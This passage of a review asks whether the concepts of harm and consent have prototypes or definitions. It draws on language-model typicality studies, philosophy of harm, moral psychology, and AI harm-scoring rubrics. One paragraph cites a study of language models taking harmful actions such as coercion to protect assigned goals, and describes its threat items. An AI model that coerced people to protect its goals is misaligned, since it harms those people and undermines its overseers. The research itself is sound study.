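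To study category boundaries, one study used the k-means algorithm to sort each model's embeddings into as many clusters as there were human categories. It then measured how well the clusters matched the categories on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is a perfect match. Every model did better than chance. The average was about 0.45 for the embeddings at a model's input and about 0.55 for the best of its internal layers, where the embeddings also reflect context. BERT-large reached 0.60, as good as or better than models a hundred times its size.

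To test typicality, Shani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each item and the name of its category, and compared it with human ratings. At the input layer, BERT had a rank correlation of 0.38 with those ratings, but most of the models that generate text, such as Llama and Qwen, were below 0.15. The internal layers that best separated the categories matched the typicality ratings less closely than the input layer did. They concluded that models capture the broad boundaries of human categories but miss much of the structure within them.

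Shani and colleagues' finding does not show that language models have no prototypes. They say that the embeddings miss the "prototype structure" of categories, but also that they are not deciding between prototype and exemplar theories. They measured cosine similarities between words and did not ask any model about typicality. Renner and colleagues showed that different ways of reading the same model can give quite different correlations. A model with a low correlation here could still give sensible ratings when asked.

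Shani and colleagues also scored how efficiently a set of categories summarises its items. The score adds two costs, and lower is better:

score = complexity + β × distortion

Complexity is the number of bits that an item's category gives about which item it is. For N items in categories of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on, it equals log₂N − (1/N)(n₁log₂n₁ + n₂log₂n₂ + …). For eight items in two groups of four, it is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its category, and its weight, β, was 1. The models' clusters always scored better than the human categories. Shani and colleagues suggest that models optimise for statistical compression, while people keep categories that are less compact but more flexible.

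The setup of this comparison seems to favour the models. K-means forms clusters with little spread, and spread is one of the two things the score penalises. People don't supply embeddings, so the researchers had to use model embeddings to measure the spread of the human categories too. People's categories might look much more efficient if researchers could measure the distances people perceive between items.

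### Asking chat models for ratings

Direct questions have produced much higher correlations. In *The impact of ChatGPT on human data collection*, Heyman and Heyman (2023) gave ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) lists of items and asked it to rate how typical each was of its category. On average, its ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with those of Dutch-speaking students, 0.64 with those of younger English speakers, and 0.60 with those of older English speakers. When the researchers repeated the task with ChatGPT a few days later, the two sets of ratings had an average correlation of about 0.85, similar to the correlation when people repeat the task after a day.

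The averages combine categories with very different results. ChatGPT's ratings correlated with those of the Dutch-speaking students at 0.92 for musical instruments but only 0.19 for birds. It agreed with the group average more than any of the 28 students did on instruments, and less than any of them on birds. The low correlation for birds suggests that ChatGPT was not just repeating what it had read about psychology experiments. If it had been, birds should have been one of its better categories, because they are the textbook example of typicality.

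In *Uncovering the semantics of concepts using GPT-4*, Le Mens, Kovács and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 how typical books were of the mystery and romance genres, and how typical tweets by members of Congress were of the Democratic and Republican parties. They averaged 20 scores from 0 to 100 for each text, although the scores varied so little that averaging made little difference. They collected the tweets after GPT-4's training data ended, so GPT-4 is very unlikely to have seen them.

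Across 1,000 books, half of them mysteries, a single score from GPT-4 for how typical each book was of the mystery genre had a correlation of 0.91 with the average human rating. A model that could only tell mysteries from other books would still get a fairly high correlation. Among the mysteries alone, the correlation was 0.74. It was 0.70 among romances, and 0.52 among tweets by Democrats rated for how typical they were of the Democratic Party. These are still clear gradients, and they are better evidence about typicality because all the items belong to the category.

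Le Mens and colleagues compared these scores with an earlier measure of their own. They had trained BERT to classify texts and used the logarithm of the probability it gave that a text belonged to the category. That measure uses a graded verdict about membership as a proxy for one about typicality. Its correlations were 0.67 for the mysteries, 0.54 for the romances and 0.30 for the Democrats' tweets, all lower than GPT-4's. Some of the difference is probably due to GPT-4 being a better model. But a measure of membership should also do worse within a category, because a classifier can give two books the same probability even when people find one more typical than the other.

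Chat models can rate features as well as items. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) asked models how likely a member of a category is to have some feature, and how strongly the feature indicates the category. GPT-4.1's ratings correlated with people's at 0.84 and 0.70. Some smaller models did much worse, with correlations as low as 0.38 and 0.34. The results show that a model can report on features fairly accurately, which matters because prototype accounts explain typicality by the features that members share. But the model may not use those features when it judges typicality.

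Researchers can also ask for an example instead of a rating. *The One-Word Census* (2026) had 105 models name one member of each of 96 categories. In 28 categories, a single answer, such as "hammer" or "oak", made up at least 80 per cent of all answers. For "virtue", the most common answer, "honesty", made up only 23 per cent. Abstract moral categories may therefore have a less obvious best example than tools or trees, though one category is weak evidence. The method also reveals little beyond the top answer. If a model always answers "hammer", researchers cannot tell whether it would rate a saw above a chisel.

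### Words that occur together

A model's ratings might correlate highly with human ratings only because the model rates an item as typical when the item and the category word often occur together in its training text. If "robin" appears near "bird" more often than "penguin" does, a model could learn to rate robins as more typical without representing anything about wings, song or size.

A standard measure of how often two words occur together is *pointwise mutual information*, or PMI. It compares how often they actually appear together with how often they would by chance:

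PMI = log₂ [p(both words) ÷ (p(first word) × p(second word))]

Suppose "robin" appears in 1 document in 1,000 and "bird" in 1 in 100. If the two words were independent, both would appear in 1 document in 100,000. If they appear together in 50 out of 100,000, that is 50 times as often as expected by chance, and the PMI is about 5.6.

This is different from how common the item is by itself. Roberts and colleagues found no correlation between Rosch's ratings and how often the items occurred in BERT's training text. Renner and colleagues found that Wikipedia word counts hardly predicted Rosch's ratings (0.06) but somewhat predicted Morrow and Duffy's (about 0.3). Roberts and colleagues also found that the typicality effect was stronger in categories whose items were common in the training text, with a correlation of 0.7. The correlation rose to 0.98 when they left out tools and toys, but they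 did this after seeing that those two categories didn't fit. So frequency may affect how well a model learns a category, even if it doesn't determine which items are typical. These results don't rule out PMI, because an item can be rare and still appear near the category word almost whenever it occurs.

How common an answer word is can also affect its probability. *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect* (2024) notes that typical items tend to get higher probabilities even when the prompt is counterfactual, most likely because the words are probable in general. A model might similarly give "yes" a high probability whatever the question. To check, a researcher can ask the opposite question ("Is this harmless?") and see whether the probabilities reverse.

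The probability a language model assigns to a sentence can reflect more than which words tend to occur together. *Shades of Zero* (2025) found that neural models could tell probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events apart, while a strong baseline that used only counts of word sequences could not. However, *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) tested 35 models on sentences that varied in how closely related their words were, and concluded that model predictions do not reliably separate impossible events from improbable ones. Whether a model goes beyond word association seems to depend on the test materials, so a researcher would have to check this for harm too.

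How often a word appears with "harm" could be misleading in either direction. The stock legal phrase "grievous bodily harm" might raise the rating of physical injuries only because "bodily" and "harm" appear side by side. But people often leave the obvious unsaid, so few writers would bother to state that a stabbing is a harm, just as few would state that a sparrow is a bird. They are more likely to use the word when it is controversial, such as when they argue about whether offensive jokes are harmful. If so, the acts that appear most often with "harm" could include some of the more doubtful examples of it.

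None of the typicality studies above compares typical and atypical items that occur equally often with the category word. Such a test would be the closest equivalent of Hampton's comparison of birds that people name equally often. For harm, a researcher could also describe the same act twice, once with a stock word like "assault" and once by saying what happened. If the model rated the second version much lower, this would suggest that the word itself was partly responsible for the higher rating, unless "assault" also implied something that the second version left out.

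### What models learn from exceptions

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) between two words ignores what the text says about them. "Airplanes are fast" and "This airplane is not fast" both put "airplane" near "fast", though the second describes an exception. *LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026) examined how such differences affect what a model learns about a category. It tested Pythia and OLMo 3, two families of models whose training text is public, on 199 pairs of a category and a feature, such as lemons and yellow.

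They measured how close a feature came to being the model's top choice for the next word:

G = log p(feature word) − log p(most probable word)

G is 0 if the feature is the top choice, and negative otherwise. The researchers then varied the context. If a model has learned that airplanes are fast, it should score "fast" higher after "Airplanes with strong engines are" than after "Airplanes are". The score should stay about the same for red airplanes, drop for airplanes with broken engines, and drop further for slow airplanes. The table shows how often the models put each pair of contexts in the right order, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

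| Expected order | How often the models got it right |
|---|---|
| Airplanes at least about as high as red airplanes | from 71% in the smallest model to 96% in two larger ones |
| Strong engines above plain airplanes | from 82% in the smallest model to about 50% in the largest |
| Red airplanes above broken engines | 45–58% |
| Broken engines above slow airplanes | 10–24% |

Larger models were better at ignoring irrelevant details, but not at using relevant ones. In the last row, the models did much worse than guessing, possibly because opposites like "slow" and "fast" often occur together, so "slow" might make "fast" more likely even though it contradicts it. If so, how often words occur together can affect a model's answer more than what the sentence means. These models only continue text, however, and a chat model might do better if asked directly whether slow airplanes are fast.

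PMI itself had little effect. In Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, the PMI of a category and feature did not correlate with how well the model handled the pair. In larger Pythia models the correlation was positive but only between 0.07 and 0.14, and it was statistically significant only in the largest. Models tended to do slightly worse on pairs that the training text repeated as flat statements, but the difference was not significant.

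To test the effect of training text, Mun and colleagues trained a small model of 68 million parameters from scratch on simple stories, adding sentences about two invented categories, poor "valins" and fast "pezzdens". They trained different versions of the model on different kinds of sentence. The version trained on a mixture of all kinds did best overall, putting 51 per cent of comparisons in the right order. The version trained only on unexplained exceptions did worst, mostly losing the general association and almost never distinguishing a weakened association from a contradicted one. So if a model's training text mentioned some kind of act mainly when it turned out to be harmless, the model might not learn that such acts are normally harmful.

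The version trained only on flat repetition kept the general association very well, but it ranked a supporting context above the bare statement only 3 per cent of the time. Adding a detail nearly always lowered the score, even when the detail should have raised it. This could mislead a researcher who studies harm with minimal pairs, which are descriptions that differ in a single feature. If a model scores "assault" higher than "assault with a hammer", it might seem to treat the hammer as making the act less of a harm, when it has only learned the shorter phrase better. To check, the researcher could add an irrelevant detail of the same length, such as "assault on a Tuesday", and see whether the score drops by as much.

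## Harm in people's and models' judgements

For birds and fruit, researchers could check a model's judgements against human typicality ratings from the 1970s. In research on harm, by contrast, philosophers have tried to define it, psychologists have mostly studied its role in moral judgement, and AI researchers have built scales to score how harmful a model's output is. All this work bears on whether harm has a definition or a prototype, but hardly any of these researchers set out to answer that question.

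### Worse off than otherwise

The definition of harm as leaving someone worse off than she would otherwise have been is what philosophers call the *counterfactual comparative account*. It compares what happened with what would have happened:

size of the harm = (her well-being without the event) − (her well-being with it)

The event harms her if the result is above zero and benefits her if it is below zero. Suppose a punch reduces a person's well-being by 2 units and a spinal injury reduces it by 500. Both count equally as harms, but the spinal injury is 250 times as severe.

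A definition can therefore predict graded ratings without a prototype. A model that applied this account perfectly would give a wide range of severity ratings, with a sharp boundary at zero.

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defined harm as a setback to a person's interests, meaning the things she has a stake in, such as her health, money, reputation and privacy. For criminal law, he also required that the setback wrong her. A shopkeeper who loses customers to a cheaper rival suffers a setback, but the rival has not wronged him. A setback must be measured against some baseline, and Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, counts Feinberg as an influential defender of the counterfactual view. Cases that trouble that view are therefore likely to trouble Feinberg's too.

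These definitions don't settle on their own whether reading the flatmate's diary harmed her. If she has an interest in privacy, then reading the diary set it back, whether or not she ever finds out. The counterfactual account can't be applied without saying what well-being consists of. If she never finds out, she is worse off if privacy is good for her in itself, but not if only her experiences matter. The philosopher Ben Bradley thinks a definition of harm should not take sides on this, so that people with different theories of well-being can share it. But then two models could use the same definition and give opposite verdicts on the diary.

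The word "harm" is also ambiguous. Bradley distinguishes an *overall* harm, which is harmful on balance, from a *pro tanto* harm, which has at least some harmful feature. Removing an inflamed appendix is not an overall harm, because the patient ends up better off, but the wound and the pain make it a pro tanto harm. Rabenberg thinks the ordinary word usually refers to something closer to pro tanto harm. So a researcher who tests a model with this example should ask it whether the operation harmed the patient *on balance*.

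### Golf clubs and a second mugger

*Harm* (Hanna, 2016) discusses Bradley's best-known objection to the counterfactual account. Batman could give Robin a set of golf clubs but doesn't. Robin is worse off than he would have been with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him, but almost nobody would agree. The account also implies that everyone constantly harms everyone else by not giving them presents.

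A defender of the account can't say that omissions never harm, because a parent who doesn't feed a baby surely harms it. The defender might say that the parent had a duty to act and Batman did not. But this makes the definition of harm depend on a prior view about right and wrong, and many people want to explain why an act was wrong by saying it did harm. Bradley also thinks a definition should not presuppose that harming is wrong.

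The account has the opposite problem with *pre-emption*, where one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. Suppose a mugger punches a woman, and his accomplice would have punched her just as hard if he hadn't. She would have been as badly off without the mugger's punch, so on this account the size of the harm is zero and the mugger did not harm her. If the accomplice would have hit her harder, the mugger's punch even counts as a benefit.

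The *historical* view instead compares the victim's situation with how she was before the event. It gives the right answer in both cases, since Robin is no worse off than before and the woman is worse off. But it gives the wrong answer in other cases. Suppose a patient is recovering quickly until a jealous colleague waters down her medicine, and she then stays as ill as she was. She is no worse off than before, but the colleague has clearly harmed her, as the counterfactual account implies.

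The philosopher Seana Shiffrin defines harm without comparisons, as a condition that clashes severely with a person's will. Rabenberg objects that mice can suffer harm although they probably have no will. He also describes a severely depressed man who has no wishes about anything. Breaking the man's arm would harm him without going against his will. And a child whose parent makes her stop playing in the mud is in a condition very much against her will, but she suffers no harm.

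Rabenberg considers a broader version on which a person suffers harm if she is in a bad state, such as poor health. This covers the mouse and the depressed man, but not a genius whose brain injury leaves her with average intelligence. She has been harmed, even though average intelligence is not a bad state. The broader version also counts some benefits as harms. In one of Rabenberg's examples, a magician replaces someone's missing arm with a mediocre one that hurts when she raises it. She now has a bad arm, but getting it did not harm her.

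The philosophers sometimes disagree about individual cases. When a billionaire loses a thousand dollars, Rabenberg thinks she suffers a minor harm, while Shiffrin thinks she suffers none. Both have thought about harm far longer than most people, and neither is missing any facts. So a model that wavered over this case would not obviously be confused, and researchers could not mark either answer as an error.

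### Whether harm has an analysis at all

Bradley (2012) concluded that no existing definition of harm works. Rabenberg reports that Bradley set seven requirements for a definition. It should stay neutral about well-being and not presuppose that harming is wrong. It should fit the clear cases and apply to beings other than healthy adult humans. It should make harm something worth caring about for one's own sake, and something that moral rules could sensibly restrict. It should also explain what all harms have in common.

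According to de Villiers-Botha's *Harm* (2018), Bradley considered the counterfactual account the most plausible one, but thought it failed because of omissions and pre-emption. He concluded that the notion of harm is too messy for serious ethical theory and should "go the way of phlogiston", the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off.

Other philosophers resist this conclusion. Hanna defends the counterfactual account against both problems, though de Villiers-Botha argues that his defence fails. Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, agree with Bradley that the leading accounts are probably false, but think a good analysis has been "right under our noses". *Doing Away with Skepticism about Harm* (2025) answers doubts like Bradley's about whether the concept can serve its purpose in ethics.

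Northcott (2015), in *Harm and Causation*, analyses harm as causing someone to be worse off, using a contrastive theory of causation, on which a cause has its effect only relative to some alternative. Such an account could say that a mugger who punches a woman harms her relative to leaving her alone, but not relative to letting his accomplice punch her. Alastair Norcross goes further, arguing that the context of a conversation determines which alternative matters. Eggleston (2025), in *Some Acts Really Harm*, replies that the standard account can still classify some acts as harmful without any such comparison. If the contrastive view is right, a model that consistently applies a definition of harm could still change its verdict on the mugger when the question is reworded.

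Bradley's conclusion is compatible with the concept of harm being either a prototype or a definition. A family-resemblance category has no common core, so anyone who looked for one would keep finding counterexamples. But philosophers could also fail to define a concept that people do apply by rule, because the rule is complicated or because "harm" covers several concepts, each with its own definition. For example, a definition of overall harm will always face counterexamples from cases where people have pro tanto harm in mind.

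The individual counterexamples are more informative than the general failure. If someone understands that Robin is worse off without the clubs but still firmly says that Batman did not harm him, she did not reach that verdict by applying the counterfactual account. The same would be true of a language model that gave both answers. But this would rule out only one definition, and the model could be using another.

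### An agent, a victim and some damage

The psychologists Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray argue for something closer to a prototype of harm. In their theory, *dyadic morality*, people judge acts by comparing them with a simple template that has two parties, an intentional agent who causes damage and a vulnerable victim who suffers it. Schein and Gray illustrate this with a sentence about a man who intentionally does something to a little girl, who then cries. The verb is made up, but readers still think the man did something immoral. They can't be recalling anything about that kind of act, so they must be relying on who did it, to whom and with what result.

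The theory treats both harm and immorality as continuous. An act seems more immoral the more clearly it seems to involve an agent, damage and a victim, which is why people condemn murder more than speeding. What matters is the harm people perceive, which may differ from what actually happened. Schein and Gray hold that people perceive this harm intuitively. Besides seeming harmful, an act must break a norm and provoke negative feelings before people condemn it.

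This template works well for the two cases that are difficult for the counterfactual account. The last column of the table gives the verdict most people would probably reach.

| Case | Leaves someone worse off than otherwise | An agent deliberately damages someone | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A punch from a lone mugger | yes | yes | harm |
| A punch that an accomplice would otherwise have thrown | no | yes | harm |
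| Batman keeps the golf clubs | yes | no | not a harm |
| Food poisoning from a careless kitchen | yes | no | harm |

If the template were a definition, the food poisoning would be a counterexample, because nobody in the kitchen intended it. If the template is a prototype, the food poisoning can still count as a harm. Suppose that damage has a weight of 3, an act that causes it a weight of 2 and intention a weight of 1, and that anything scoring above 4 is a harm. Both punches then score 6, the food poisoning scores 5 and the golf clubs score 0, so the prototype gives the right verdict in all four cases.

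This is not strong evidence for a prototype, since it is easy to find weights that fit four cases. The rule "an act harms someone if it causes damage to her" also fits them, without any weights. Unlike the rule, the weights predict that removing the intention from an already doubtful case could change it from a harm to a non-harm. Schein and Gray's writing allows either reading, since they define harm by these elements but also call the template fuzzy.

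### A template for immorality

The claim that harm is the template for immorality is different from the claim that harm itself has a prototype. A parent might judge how ill a child is mainly by how high the child's fever is. The parent's concept of fever need not be a prototype, because the parent may define a fever as a temperature above 38°C, even though temperature and the severity of illness both vary continuously.

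People could judge how immoral an act is by how much harm it does and still use a strict definition to decide what counts as harm. The counterfactual account would allow for a continuum of harm, because it gives every harm a size. Evidence that perceived harm predicts moral condemnation therefore supports the theory of dyadic morality but doesn't show how the concept of harm is structured. To show that harm has a prototype, researchers would need to find that people judge deliberate damage to a vulnerable victim to be a better example of harm than equally severe damage without those features.

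The theory also holds that when people think an act is wrong, they in turn tend to see harm in it, even if they have to imagine a victim. The two judgements can strengthen each other over time, which Schein and Gray think helps to explain why people with opposing politics come to see harm in different places. An answer to "how harmful is this?" may therefore partly express disapproval. A model trained on people's writing could easily pick up the same tendency. If it rates flag-burning as quite harmful, the rating might reflect some damage that the model associates with the act, or only the fact that many writers condemn it.

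### Harmless wrongs

The main critics of the theory point to acts that people condemn even though nobody seems to get hurt. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues used cases such as consensual incest between adults. On their view, people condemn such acts intuitively, and if they mention harm, they do so to justify the judgement afterwards. Perceived harm would then result from moral judgement rather than being its basis.

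Schein and Gray reply that the researchers considered these acts harmless, but participants saw substantial harm in them when other researchers asked. They add that the cases are bizarre, and that people may condemn an act partly because it is strange. They also object that many studies gave people plenty of time to fill in questionnaires, which measure reasoning better than intuition. They report that when researchers measured intuitive judgements, people saw harm even in the supposedly harmless acts. They think it takes effort to conclude that an act was harmless.

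Several commentators complained that the claims in early versions of the theory went beyond the evidence. Schein and Gray accept that this was true at the time, but cite studies from 2013 onwards as having narrowed the gap.

The reply about harmless wrongs is convincing against anyone who assumes that a case is harmless because the researcher designed it to be. But it also makes the theory hard to refute. Schein and Gray allow the agent to be a company or a god, the victim to be future generations or the environment, and the damage to be spiritual, so someone who condemns an act can nearly always name a victim. This may accurately describe how people think, but it does little to show where the category of harm ends, because almost anything can fall inside it.

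### The features of moral violations

Justin Landy proposed that some theories of morality are about which acts people count as moral violations, while others are about the features people associate with those acts. In *Representations of moral violations* (2016), he took the features from social domain theory, according to which people see moral violations as more wrong than breaches of convention, wrong in every culture, and harmful in themselves. For example, punching someone hurts wherever it happens, but eating steak with one's hands is offensive only where people object to it.

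For the acts, he relied on *moral foundations theory*, Haidt's rival account, which holds that people have several distinct moral concerns, including care (not hurting others), fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (bodily and spiritual purity). Political conservatives tend to give the last three more weight than liberals do. If people disagree about which acts are violations but agree on what violations are like, conservatives should rate breaches of those three concerns as more wrong, more universally wrong and more harmful in themselves than liberals do.

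Landy tested this in three studies with about 250 Americans each. They judged 25 acts, five for each concern, chosen so that the five sets had nearly the same average wrongness. In the second study, he asked people to rate from 1 to 9 whether each act was more like assaulting someone without provocation, where the bad effects are unavoidable, or more like eating with one's hands in a fancy restaurant. As a check, they also rated cruel remarks about someone's weight, which averaged 6.7, and going to a birthday party without a present, which averaged 2.3. As he predicted, conservatives saw more built-in harm in breaches of loyalty, authority and sanctity, but not in breaches of care or fairness.

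This question is close to asking whether an act resembles a typical harm, since unprovoked assault is a very typical one. Landy worried that people would compare the acts in other respects, such as how wrong they are. In the third study he dropped the examples and asked whether an act has "bad effects built in" or whether any bad effects depend on something else. He found the same political pattern. On average, people's ratings of how wrong a set of acts was had a correlation of 0.69 with their ratings of how universally wrong it was, but only 0.32 with their ratings of how much harm was built in.

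A correlation of 0.32 is only weak evidence against a theory that bases immorality on harm, even though it looks low. Landy asked whether the harm is unavoidable, not how much of it there is, and a small harm can be unavoidable. The correlations are also between people, so they show that people who are stricter about wrongness tend to see somewhat more built-in harm. They don't show whether the most wrong acts are the ones that seem most harmful.

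Landy says his argument is compatible with the classical view of concepts but does not require it. He uses "features" to mean things that people generally attribute to moral violations, whether or not they are necessary or sufficient for being one. Such features are also compatible with prototype and exemplar theories and with the dual account. Similarly, a model that describes harms as usually deliberate and painful might be listing the parts of a prototype, or things that are mostly true of acts that meet a definition.

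His results suggest another way a gradient could appear in a model. If some people see harm in insulting one's country and others do not, each person may still have a sharp boundary between harmful and harmless acts. A model trained on text by both groups could give the insult an intermediate rating, even though none of the writers thought it was moderately harmful.

### What one wrong suggests about another

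Landy and Bartels (2017), in *An Empirically-Derived Taxonomy of Moral Concepts*, studied how people group wrongs together, which ratings of features cannot show. They used a kind of inference that psychologists study with birds. People who learn a new fact about robins extend it to sparrows more readily than to geese, which suggests that they think of robins and sparrows as closely related. Landy and Bartels told people that someone had done one bad thing and asked how likely he was to do another. For example, if a person edges out someone else in a long line, how likely is he to drive past an injured man on an empty road?

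Landy and Bartels first had 1,267 people rate 244 short descriptions of acts, then chose seven for each of six concerns: the five in Landy's studies plus liberty. Each set's average wrongness rating was between 5.20 and 5.26 on a scale from 1 to 9. Without this matching, people might have grouped the acts by severity, assuming that someone who does one terrible thing would do another. They added seven breaches of etiquette and seven neutral acts, such as parasailing.

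In the first study, 372 people each made 64 of these judgements. They agreed enough to suggest shared beliefs. Landy and Bartels averaged the judgements in both directions to measure how closely two kinds of act were related. The relatedness of care violations to each kind of act was as follows.

| Kind of act | Relatedness to care violations |
|---|---|
| Other care violations | 60% |
| Authority violations | 56% |
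| Breaches of etiquette | 53% |
| Fairness violations | 52% |
| Loyalty violations | 52% |
| Liberty violations | 45% |
| Neutral acts | 38% |
| Purity violations | 37% |

A statistical method that groups similar items put care, fairness, authority, loyalty and etiquette together, and kept liberty and purity apart. Landy and Bartels tentatively called the large group "propriety". A grouping based on moral foundations theory would instead put care, fairness and liberty in one group and loyalty, authority and purity in another.

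The later studies compared the two groupings where they disagreed. When people chose which of two past acts made a new one more likely, they followed the propriety grouping 61 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. When they chose which of two new acts was more likely given a past one, the figure was 74 per cent. But purity violations are rare, so people may have avoided them for that reason alone. To allow for this, another study subtracted how likely people thought an act was with no information about the person:

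support = (likelihood given the earlier act) − (likelihood with no information)

If people put the chance of driving past the injured man at 30 per cent, and raise it to 65 per cent after learning about the line, the support is 35 points. Under the propriety grouping, an act from the same group gave 13.3 points of support on average, and an act from another group gave 3.6. Under the rival grouping, the averages were 11.6 and 5.3. Acts from the same group therefore gave more support under both groupings, but the difference was larger under the propriety grouping. In a final study, people learned about two past acts instead of one, and the propriety grouping fitted the judgements of 96 per cent of them better than the rival grouping did.

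Landy and Bartels doubt that propriety has necessary and sufficient conditions, and describe what its members share as a family resemblance. Their data don't test this, because groups can emerge from people's judgements whether or not a rule defines each group. For example, people's inferences about numbers might group the even ones together, and a rule does define those. Landy and Bartels also adopted the working assumption that people organise moral concepts in a hierarchy.

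The results may also reflect beliefs about character rather than concepts of wrongs, because participants had to predict what a person would do. Landy and Bartels themselves suggest that observers sort people into types such as "rule-breaker" or "bully". Someone who thinks rude people are also callous would judge etiquette and care to be closely related, even if her concepts of rudeness and harm were quite separate.

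The most interesting figures for harm may be the 60 per cent for two care violations and the 56 per cent for a care violation and an authority violation. If people had a distinct category of harmful acts and used it in these predictions, we might expect a bigger difference. But not all care violations are harms. Driving past the injured man is a failure to benefit him, like keeping the golf clubs from Robin, and people who think it shows a lack of care might still deny that the driver harmed him.

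### Scoring harm with language models

AI researchers usually ask about harm for a practical reason, such as checking whether a model will help someone do something dangerous. In a typical example, *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) uses a language model as a judge, which reads a user's instruction and an assistant's response and scores the response for harm from 1 to 5. The judge is told that the assistant should generally refuse or deflect the instruction. A response scores 1 if it declines or redirects the user to something safe, 2 if it offers only warnings or general information, and 3 if it engages with the request with an evident lack of discernment. The judge must treat incomplete but harmful content as partial compliance.

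This is mostly a scale of compliance. A refusal to help build a bomb and a refusal to write an insulting poem would both score 1, although the first request could lead to far more harm. The judge also returns its confidence in the score, but this doesn't measure the degree to which something is a harm. Most importantly, the prompt defines each score. Following the rubric consistently shows that the judge can apply a rule someone else wrote, and any gradation in its scores comes from the rubric, which has five grades.

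*SHARP* (2026) has three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) judge responses without knowing which model wrote them. Each judge gives some yes-or-no answers and some severity scores, which the researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. They then combine the judges' answers into an estimate of harm for each prompt on several dimensions. The yes-or-no answers are part of assessing a response, and do not judge whether an act counts as a harm. *SHARP* warns that its scores depend on the choice of judges and are not meant as normative labels of harm.

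Comparisons avoid some problems with numerical scales, because a model only has to choose between two items. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) uses comparisons to estimate a scale of harm for each model. Its items include 18 harmful acts, one at each of three levels of intended severity in each of six categories. For coercion, the lowest level is threatening to reveal a minor embarrassing mistake, and the next is threatening to reveal a private affair. Four other outcomes with stated quantities serve as reference points for severity.

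A common way to turn comparisons into a scale is the Bradley–Terry model (named after a different Bradley). It gives each item a score and assumes that:

chance of judging A worse than B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b))

where a and b are the two scores. If a model judges A worse than B 75 per cent of the time, the difference between their scores is about 1.1. If it also judges B worse than C 75 per cent of the time, then A is about 2.2 above C, and the model should judge A worse than C 90 per cent of the time. Researchers can check whether it does, which is a useful test of whether the model's comparisons fit on a single scale.

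But only the differences between scores matter in this formula. Adding 10 to every score would leave all the predictions unchanged, so no score marks the point where harm begins. The method would produce a scale for 22 harmless items just as readily as for 22 clear harms. The scale therefore can't show whether a model's concept of harm has a boundary, or where that boundary is. The researchers decided which items counted as harms when they chose them, as Rosch and Mervis did with weapons and vegetables.

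### Agreement with people

The best human data on requests to AI systems come from *PluriHarms* (2026), in which 100 people each rated how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. The researchers had generated the prompts to cover a range of intended harm levels from 0 to 1. These levels had a rank correlation of 0.59 with people's ratings, so the procedure for writing prompts roughly tracked people's judgements. The correlation does not measure how closely a model's own ratings of the prompts would match people's. Because people rated harmfulness, even a perfect match would be agreement about severity, not typicality.

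People disagreed most about prompts with intended levels between 0.4 and 0.8. An average rating of 50 could mean that everyone found a prompt moderately harmful, or that half of them gave it 0 and the other half 100. The scale itself partly explains the greater disagreement in the middle. If the average rating is m, the variance can be at most m(100 − m), so the standard deviation can reach 50 when the average is 50, but only 30 when it is 90. Still, few people may have given these prompts a rating close to the average. A model trained to match such averages would learn to give intermediate scores to prompts that many people consider either clearly harmful or clearly fine.

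No published study appears to have asked a language model how typical various acts are as examples of harm, or compared such ratings with its separate judgements of whether the acts are harms. A researcher could take some of the materials from existing instruments, such as the threats to reveal a mistake and to reveal an affair. The researcher could ask a model how good an example of harm each threat is, and then ask separately whether each is a harm at all. If the model rated the two threats as equally good examples but judged the second much worse, that would at least suggest its typicality ratings were not simply measuring severity.

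## Consent in people's and models' judgements

Consent looks like a better candidate for a definition than harm, because philosophers largely agree about what makes consent valid but disagree about what harm is. If the flatmate says "yes, go ahead", reading her diary no longer wrongs her, as long as her consent meets the three conditions listed in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*. She must be capable of making her own decisions (capacity), agree voluntarily (voluntariness), and understand what she is agreeing to (information). *Commonsense Consent* (2020), by the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers, describes much the same list as the canonical view.

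Written as a rule, the definition is a product:

valid consent = agreement × capacity × information × voluntariness

Each term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it fails. A single 0 makes the product 0, so the flatmate has not validly consented if she was too drunk to think, if the reader lied to her about what he would read, or if he threatened her. On a prototype account, these conditions would be weighted features, and an agreement that lacked one of them could still exceed the cutoff. Researchers can therefore test the definition by removing one condition at a time and checking whether people then judge that there was no consent.

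### Agreement because of a lie

Sommers began with the information condition. In her scenarios, one person will agree to something only if a certain fact is true, and the other lies about that fact to get consent. She notes that few scholars would call this consent valid.

In the first scenario, Ellen makes clear that she won't sleep with married men. Frank is married but tells her he isn't, and she agrees to sleep with him. One hundred American adults rated whether Ellen gave consent, from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). The answer by the textbook definition is 0, but only four people gave it. The average rating was 77, and 32 per cent chose 100.

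These people still disapproved of Frank. On similar scales, they gave him 13 for likeability and his behaviour 85 for wrongness. Other scenarios also suggest that consent ratings measure more than disapproval or harm. In one, a woman agrees to sleep with a man who lies about having HIV. Participants rated her consent at 49 on average when she caught the virus and 54 when she didn't, not a significant difference. In another, police lie about what they are searching for and find either child pornography or a bootleg recording of a musical. Participants thought much worse of the man with the pornography, but their ratings of consent to the search did not differ significantly. Ratings of harm may be harder to separate from disapproval, if Schein and Gray are right that people see harm in whatever they condemn.

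The result also held in scenarios that did not involve sex. The average was 67 for a patient whose surgeon lied that insurance would cover an ankle operation, and 82 for a man who let the police search his flat because they lied about what they were looking for. It was 73 both for a volunteer who joined a study after an investigator lied about its purpose and for house buyers whose seller lied about termites. When Sommers gave five of the scenarios to a nationally representative sample, most people again saw consent in all five, and the results did not differ significantly between scenarios.

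Ratings in the HIV scenario averaged 49 on a scale from 0 to 100, but few people seem to have thought that the woman had half consented. They mostly disagreed with each other. The standard deviation was 42, and with that average it can't exceed 50, which would require everyone to answer 0 or 100. Many people must therefore have given ratings near one end or the other.

### Refusals, threats and drink

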